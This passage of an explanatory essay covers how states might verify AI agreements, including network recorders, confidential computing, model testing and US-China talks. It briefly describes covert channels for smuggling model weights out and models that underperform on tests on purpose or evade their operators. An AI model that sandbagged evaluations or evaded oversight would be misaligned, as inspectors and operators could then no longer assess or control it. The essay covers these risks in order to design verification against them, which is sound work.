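The number of checks inspectors need does not depend on how much data the site handles. If the host has lied about one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one lie.

The host might also hide messages in the timing of its data or in the technical labels attached to each packet. The recorder therefore evens out the timing and replaces the labels with random numbers. Both sides contribute to these numbers, so neither can choose them. Some leakage would remain, but at 1,000 bytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 32 years to smuggle out. At a million bytes a second it would take less than 12 days, so the designers have to know roughly how fast data can leak.

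This recorder would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables. It would not prevent the training run itself, and guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying the model out on a disk.

### The comparison with Votkinsk

The recorder resembles the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk, which could distinguish a banned SS-20 from a legal SS-25 while revealing almost nothing else about the SS-25. Similarly, a hash shows whether the data the host later hands over match the data that passed through the cable, without revealing their contents.

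However, the scanner's measurement was enough to show whether the missile was legal, while a matching hash shows only that the host has not altered its records. Someone still has to examine the records to decide whether the work was allowed, and that examination could leak secrets. The slow link between groups of chips is more like the scanner, because inspectors can measure its speed and learn directly whether ordinary large-scale training is practical.

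The dispute that delayed the scanner in 1990 was partly about how the Americans would store its tapes. A device that recorded hashes of all of a company's traffic would raise similar questions about who keeps which records and for how long.

### Testing a model without copying it

Some agreements might limit what a model can do, for example by forbidding the release of one that can help an amateur build a biological weapon. Inspectors would then need to test the model, but its developer will not hand over a copy. The inspectors would also need to keep their test questions secret, or the developer could train the model to pass.

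Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both sides build, inspect and guard. The developer gives the inspectors a hash of the model it is using, then sends the encrypted model to the center. Computers there confirm that the model matches the hash, so the developer cannot substitute a weaker one. They then run the secret tests, release only the results and delete the model. In one version, both sides encrypt a new model as soon as training ends, and the developer cannot use it until the inspectors provide their key.

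Many Nvidia chips already have confidential computing, which could help because it keeps data encrypted while the chip processes it and lets outsiders confirm which program is running. But Nvidia did not design the version on its H100-generation chips to withstand a sophisticated physical attack. The neutral center would also need advanced chips, which neither side can fully inspect. One solution would be to isolate the building so that a compromised chip could not send anything out, and to have each side run the tests on its own machines and compare answers.

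Even with perfect security, the tests might not measure the right thing. A model might perform badly on purpose, or its developer might have trained it to hide an ability. MIRI wrote in March 2026 that AI capabilities were still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. Many models now rely on the internet, and a sealed center is poorly suited to testing them because an open connection would let them send data out.

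*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) raises a more basic problem. Even if inspectors established beyond doubt that a model scored below the limit on an agreed test, the limit might still not prevent the harm that worried both governments.

### What could start now

The Oxford Martin report gives rough judgments of what states could verify today and what they could verify after five years of serious effort.

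| Agreement | Today | After five years of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips, or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, on the same condition |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centers compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Harack and colleagues see two ways to check what data centers compute. One uses confidential computing, which some leading chips already support, and governments could introduce it fairly quickly where those chips are in use. The other uses new recorders on the network, and these would also work with older chips. They estimate that engineers could design, build and install equipment outside the chips in perhaps as little as several months of focused work. New features inside the chips would take several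 years, because manufacturers would have to redesign the chips and then replace those in use.

The estimate of several months is probably too optimistic for a complete system, because a recorder adds little if spies can get around it. The same report says that no civilian AI data center is believed to be secure against a capable state, and that making one secure would take years.

Scher and Thiergart argue in the longer MIRI study that governments which allow more physical access can manage with less technology. A chip that reports its own location needs better security than current chips have, but an inspector with a camera can establish a chip's location now. Inspectors who can examine the cables can enforce a slow link without seeing any code. The argument is strong for the first two claims, about where the chips are, and for simple limits on training. It is much weaker for testing models,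 because even full access to a building will not show what a model can do. Each extra visitor or device also creates another opportunity for spying.

Employees could provide evidence before the verification equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues list six largely separate sources of evidence: features in the chips, network recorders, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with employees, and national intelligence. They consider whistleblower programs and interviews the easiest to start, and warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Harack and colleagues are less confident in evidence from employees, because a government could restrict secret work to people it trusts.

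By late 2026 researchers had tested a few of these tools, but most were still designs.

| Tool | Purpose | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, seals and cameras | Show that chips are present and stay put | Decades of use in nuclear inspections; inspectors could apply them to chips almost at once |
| Location by response time | Show roughly where a chip is | H100s already have a secret key, but a state might extract it |
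| Confidential computing | Show which program ran, and keep data private | On sale, but not built to resist a determined state |
| Power measurements | Check declared work | Researchers have made measurements on an Nvidia H200 |
| Network recorder | Record what enters and leaves | A design; Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration in a few months |
| Secure processor beside each chip | Check or restrict what the chip does | A design; Scher and Thiergart estimate less than two years to develop and test one version |
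| Jointly trusted data center | Repeat declared work and test models | Still a research goal |
| Joint approval of training runs | Stop a run from starting until every party signs | No prototype |

The power measurements come closest to a real test of whether inspectors could tell what a chip is doing. But a government trying to deceive inspectors would have months to disguise its training, and would tailor the disguise to whatever they measured.

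### The record of nuclear inspections

Baker's 2023 study concludes that the problems of checking AI need not be worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame, provided that engineers first develop private, secure and affordable ways to inspect chips. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, so there is a precedent for requesting a list of data centers. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting AI chips would cost about the same as inspecting nuclear plants or less, and at worst less than ten times as much.

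Baker found no known major failure of the strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear treaty, although earlier, weaker systems did fail. Until the 1990s, IAEA inspectors concentrated on plants that states had declared, partly because negotiators assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report any secret ones. Inspectors learned only after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had run a secret weapons program in buildings next to some they had visited. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under these rules. An AI agreement that checked declared data centers thoroughly and left the rest to satellites could fail in the same way.

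Few states are known to have tried to cheat the stronger verification systems, so their good record is only limited reassurance. Whether the record is good also depends on what counts as a major failure, since INF inspectors did not find the SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had already given to East Germany.

Baker also notes that each of the strongest systems grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A modest agreement to count chips could therefore be useful even if it left large gaps, as long as its members could easily strengthen it later.

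### An inspectorate for AI

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, analyzes a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Uppsala University published the paper, which grew out of a two-day research event, in June 2026. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95 percent of the time. Treaties among many states relied on an international organization's inspectors 47 percent of the time, about ten times as often as two-state treaties did. Those organizations also used remote equipment, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other. All ten promises in the database not to interfere with national technical means came from two-state treaties.

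Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organization for AI, modeled partly on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical plants. It would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and others when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have often been unwilling to accuse a state that has a powerful ally.

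The data show what states chose, which may not be what worked. The proposal also assumes a treaty with many members. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the same data would suggest that the two countries inspect each other. Automatic inspections could also target the wrong facilities, since other industries can look much like data centers in electricity records.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify three ways AI differs from earlier subjects of arms control. One is that the same chips can train a medical model or a model that writes cyberweapons, so inspectors have to judge whether a model's abilities are dangerous. The researchers contrast this with sarin, a nerve gas with no civilian use. The contrast is weaker for uranium enrichment, which has both civilian and military uses.

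Counting chips does not require senior AI engineers, but judging a training record or designing a test for a model probably does. Such engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year at leading AI companies, while inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn about $80,000 to $130,000. The OPCW also makes its inspectors leave after seven years.

The last difference is how quickly the technology changes. The inspection rules for chemical weapons date from 1997 and still largely work, while AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. At Votkinsk, inspectors could rely on the same 20-centimeter difference between the banned and legal missiles for as long as the plant made the SS-25. A speed limit on the links between chips might stop working as soon as someone found a way to train with slower links. A treaty could allow for this by letting its members update inspection techniques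 by majority vote. According to Baker's history of the IAEA, the agency's members could adopt some new techniques this way, but changes that each national legislature had to approve took years longer, and some states never accepted them.

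## Whether monitoring could ease rivalry over AI

Even if inspectors had every tool they needed, the United States and China would still have to want an agreement. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a case in which they might want one. Each country would announce in advance any training run above an agreed number of operations and submit it to monitoring. Neither would have to cancel or shrink a run.

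National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large chip clusters to keep records that show any tampering. A secretariat run by both governments would compare these records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site when they did not match. The arrangement resembles the rules for military exercises in the Stockholm Document of 1986.

Monitoring would give each side warning of the other's progress. A government that suddenly discovers a rival's much better model might have to respond with an expensive crash program. Daley thinks both countries could prefer declarations to secrecy if the harm from such an emergency would outweigh the gain from hiding a training run, and if neither expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly. He assumes both conditions without trying to show that they hold.

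### Why a country in the lead might refuse

Suppose the United States has a 60 percent chance of being first to an important AI capability, and China has the other 40 percent. Without declarations, the first country gains from surprising the other, and the other loses from being unprepared. Assume that declarations would give each country time to match the other, so neither would gain or lose. The table shows each country's expected gain or loss without an agreement, using made-up values.

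| If a lead is | First place gains | Second place loses | US expects | China expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived | 4 | 10 | −1.6 | −4.4 |
| Decisive | 100 | 100 | +20 | −20 |
| Decisive, and second place is a catastrophe | 100 | 200 | −20 | −80 |

Both countries lose by secrecy and should sign an agreement if a lead in AI is short-lived. But if the lead is decisive, the United States does better without an agreement, and only China wants the warning monitoring would give. Daley makes this his main condition, writing that the country behind may welcome monitoring but the leader would have no incentive to take part.

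A leading country that believes everything is at stake in an AI race may still want an agreement if it seriously doubts it will win. In Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib write that winning might bring unassailable military dominance, but coming second could mean annihilation if a war broke out. If losing is twice as bad as winning is good, the United States should refuse an agreement only when it is more than two-thirds sure of being first.

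Some leaders talk as if the winner will take everything. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes Trump saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, which is ambitious but does not imply that second place is worthless.

The same belief also raises the reward for cheating, and in Coe and Vaynman's model a higher reward makes any deal harder to reach, with or without inspectors.

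### Which beliefs evidence could correct

The belief that the winner of an AI race takes everything depends partly on how far apart the two countries are in AI and partly on what a lead would be worth. Monitoring can help show the size of the gap, but it can do little to establish what a lead would be worth, because that is a prediction about a technology nobody has built yet.

Even the size of the gap depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger suggests that China is far behind in computing capacity. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was "probably many years behind" in making its own AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he also warned of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. The Carnegie Endowment argues that Chinese researchers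 have been very inventive with much less computing power, and that future advances in AI testing and safety could just as well come from China. An official who counted chips might therefore expect a longer American lead than one who tested finished models. To correct both estimates, the two governments would need to share more than a list of data centers.

Evidence would reassure a government most when it fears a secret project that does not exist. If American officials feared a hidden Chinese training run and a full account of China's chips ruled one out, they would have less reason to hurry. U-2 flights similarly eased fears of a bomber gap. But a false alarm about China could persist for the same reasons that belief in the missile gap did, since a company that opposes regulation can benefit when a rival seems close behind.

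Accurate information can also make an agreement less likely. If monitoring showed that the American lead was large, the United States might raise its estimate of its chance of being first from 60 to 90 percent. It would then expect to gain without an agreement in every row of the table, by 2.6 even when a lead is short-lived. China would have more reason to want declarations but less to offer in return. It might also do something risky to catch up, as Khrushchev may have done in Cuba.

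The example leaves out dangers that both countries share, such as losing control of an AI system. If a training run could harm the country that starts it, even a confident leader might want both sides to slow down. Alarming evidence could then help, because a test showing that advanced models evade their operators would frighten both governments for the same reason. A test showing that one country's models are much better would frighten only its rival.

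### How doubt and fear of spying feed each other

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring might not bring an agreement closer. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in a month. Suppose the two countries have to declare any run above 10²⁵, and a Chinese company reports that its cluster was busy for 60 percent of the month. That is 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which could be hundreds of small experiments or one illegal run. The secretariat could tell them apart with hourly records of which chips had worked together.

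Hourly records would also show how often the company runs experiments, how reliable its chips are and perhaps when its next model is due. Analysts could learn more by combining the records with satellite images, job advertisements and power data. They could also store everything and study it later with better AI, so the company could not know how much it was revealing. China might therefore agree to release only monthly totals. Those would leave the Americans in doubt, and members of Congress who disliked the agreement could cite that doubt to demand inspections. Chinese officials would then worry more about spying and might restrict the records further.

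American export controls give China another reason to withhold information about its computing. According to AsiaOne, the Commerce Department took steps in November to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers that Chinese companies rent. If China gave a detailed account of its computing, American officials would learn which restrictions hurt most. China could therefore have good reason to withhold that account even if it was complying fully with an AI agreement.

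Daley uses an example from Gallagher's history of nuclear test bans to show how doubt can serve as a political weapon. A state can muffle an underground test by setting off the bomb in a very large cavity. The method was real, but nobody knew how well it would work or whether the digging would reveal it. Opponents of a test ban assumed that everything would go right for the cheater and concluded that no ban was verifiable. Supporters pointed to the difficulty of the method and the consequences for a government caught trying it. Daley proposes two ways to slow this cycle of objections. The first, which he calls filterability, is to design monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined government. The second is to have a panel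 that both sides trust test possible ways of cheating in advance, which would make it harder for opponents to produce a new objection each time an agreement came close.

The history of the INF Treaty suggests that demands for access can also shrink, since American officials asked for less once Soviet inspectors would get the same rights. A government that asks for hourly records of Chinese training runs would have to supply records of its own. This should restrain officials who want an agreement and have secrets to protect, though not opponents looking for a reason to reject one.

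AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic about what inspectors could already do. It proposes that inspectors work alongside staff at AI companies and data centers, question the staff, and examine the equipment by hand, and it argues that this would make a large secret training run extremely difficult. That is probably true of declared sites, but it requires the kind of access that Daley expects governments to refuse.

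Monitors also have to discover a banned run before the developer finishes the model and copies it, or the discovery will come too late to serve as a warning. Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections. The threshold would also need regular revision, partly because developers can now improve a model's results by giving it more computing time for each question, without a new training run to declare.

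### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

*Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), by James McKeon and Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, offers related advice to people working on AI verification. Panda and McKeon write that the more harm a technology could do, the less a government can dismiss the worst case. American planners never entirely stopped fearing a Soviet first strike, and some officials now fear that a rival will reach a crucial AI threshold first. In their view, good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. This applies to a treaty's critics too, since any system will fail against a cheater who never makes a mistake.

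Panda is also skeptical of comparing AI with nuclear weapons, and he and Chris LaRoche published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* on the problems with the analogy. He and McKeon still think verification is one of the areas where the analogy can be useful, but they think AI writers often confuse the IAEA's checks on civilian programs inside a country with checks on what rival states have promised each other. A system built for those civilian checks would not necessarily suit an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

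Scholars very often draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz object that nuclear policy is a poor model for AI because AI is a general-purpose technology. Their objection is strongest against plans to keep AI in a few countries' hands and weaker against a duty to declare the largest training runs, which would not affect ordinary uses.

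More important for rivalry, Daley himself cautions that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and that each could destroy the other. If AI gave one country a lasting monopoly, there might be no such balance to preserve. He therefore borrows the methods of Cold War verification, such as ways of weighing access against secrecy, without assuming that the superpowers' reasons for restraint will apply to AI.

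### Technical work before a treaty

Panda and McKeon think the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political, and expect the same for AI. They still advise doing the technical work now, even if an agreement looks unlikely, so that negotiators can use it if the politics change. They propose an exchange between experts in nuclear and AI verification.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is one precedent for starting early. Daley prefers the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. AI is changing too fast for a 20-year program, so he suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps unofficial or run separately in each country. For example, engineers could hide a training run among ordinary work on their own chips, then measure how quickly a monitoring system finds it and what else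 the system reveals.

Such tests would not commit anyone to a treaty, which makes them easier to start. But they would let each government see how the other's engineers think about evasion, and officials might find that too risky.

Countries without leading AI companies could help by serving as inspectors. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) argues that a country with such companies would be trusted less in that role, because it could go easy on them or use inspections to copy their rivals. The article recommends Australia, which has no leading AI companies and already hosts 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test-ban treaty, but acknowledges that China would not regard an American ally as neutral.

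### The American and Chinese talks

Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held the first session in September as part of a round of trade talks. Bessent said that month that it was very important for the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency" with each other.

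Xi visited Washington later in September. Both governments then announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that term. The Chinese announcement still used "AI".

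Lonergan writes that the announced measures have no verification or enforcement mechanism and do not amount to arms control. She calls them confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental conflict. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

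The channel could still improve what each side knows. A government chooses which incidents to report, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that there were no incidents. But the other side could compare the alerts it receives with what its own intelligence agencies find, and would gradually learn how much to trust them.

Bessent said on November 10 that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange comes closest to the joint technical work that Daley recommends. It would help each government test its own country's models but would not give either access to the other's.

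Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Afterward Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement.

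A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions would be among the hardest to verify. A satellite cannot show whether an officer or a computer chose a target. To find out, an inspector would need access to the command system, which is one of the last places a government would open to a rival. Even then, a log could show that someone pressed a button but not whether that person had thought about the decision.

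At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, when leaders of the G20 group of major economies gather in Miami.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to reach an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), published on November 30, lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the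 hands of "bad actors".

The third aim is a commitment to outside checking, which the American and Chinese announcements lack. But the experts would check companies, and the proposal does not provide for one government to check another. It also sets no limit on computing power or training runs that an inspector could measure. The experts might never learn of a state's own secret project.

The Compact could still make later verification easier. If governments agreed on what counts as an incident and how to test a model, they would have some of the definitions a treaty needs. Britain has offered to help other countries through its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and plans to publish draft international standards before the Miami summit. By the Lowy Institute's reasoning, rivals might not fully trust Britain as an inspector, because Google DeepMind is based in London.

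Burnham also needs support from governments that want different things. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a very tight timetable. An agreement without mutual inspection is easier for the United States and China to sign, but neither would learn much from it about what the other is building.
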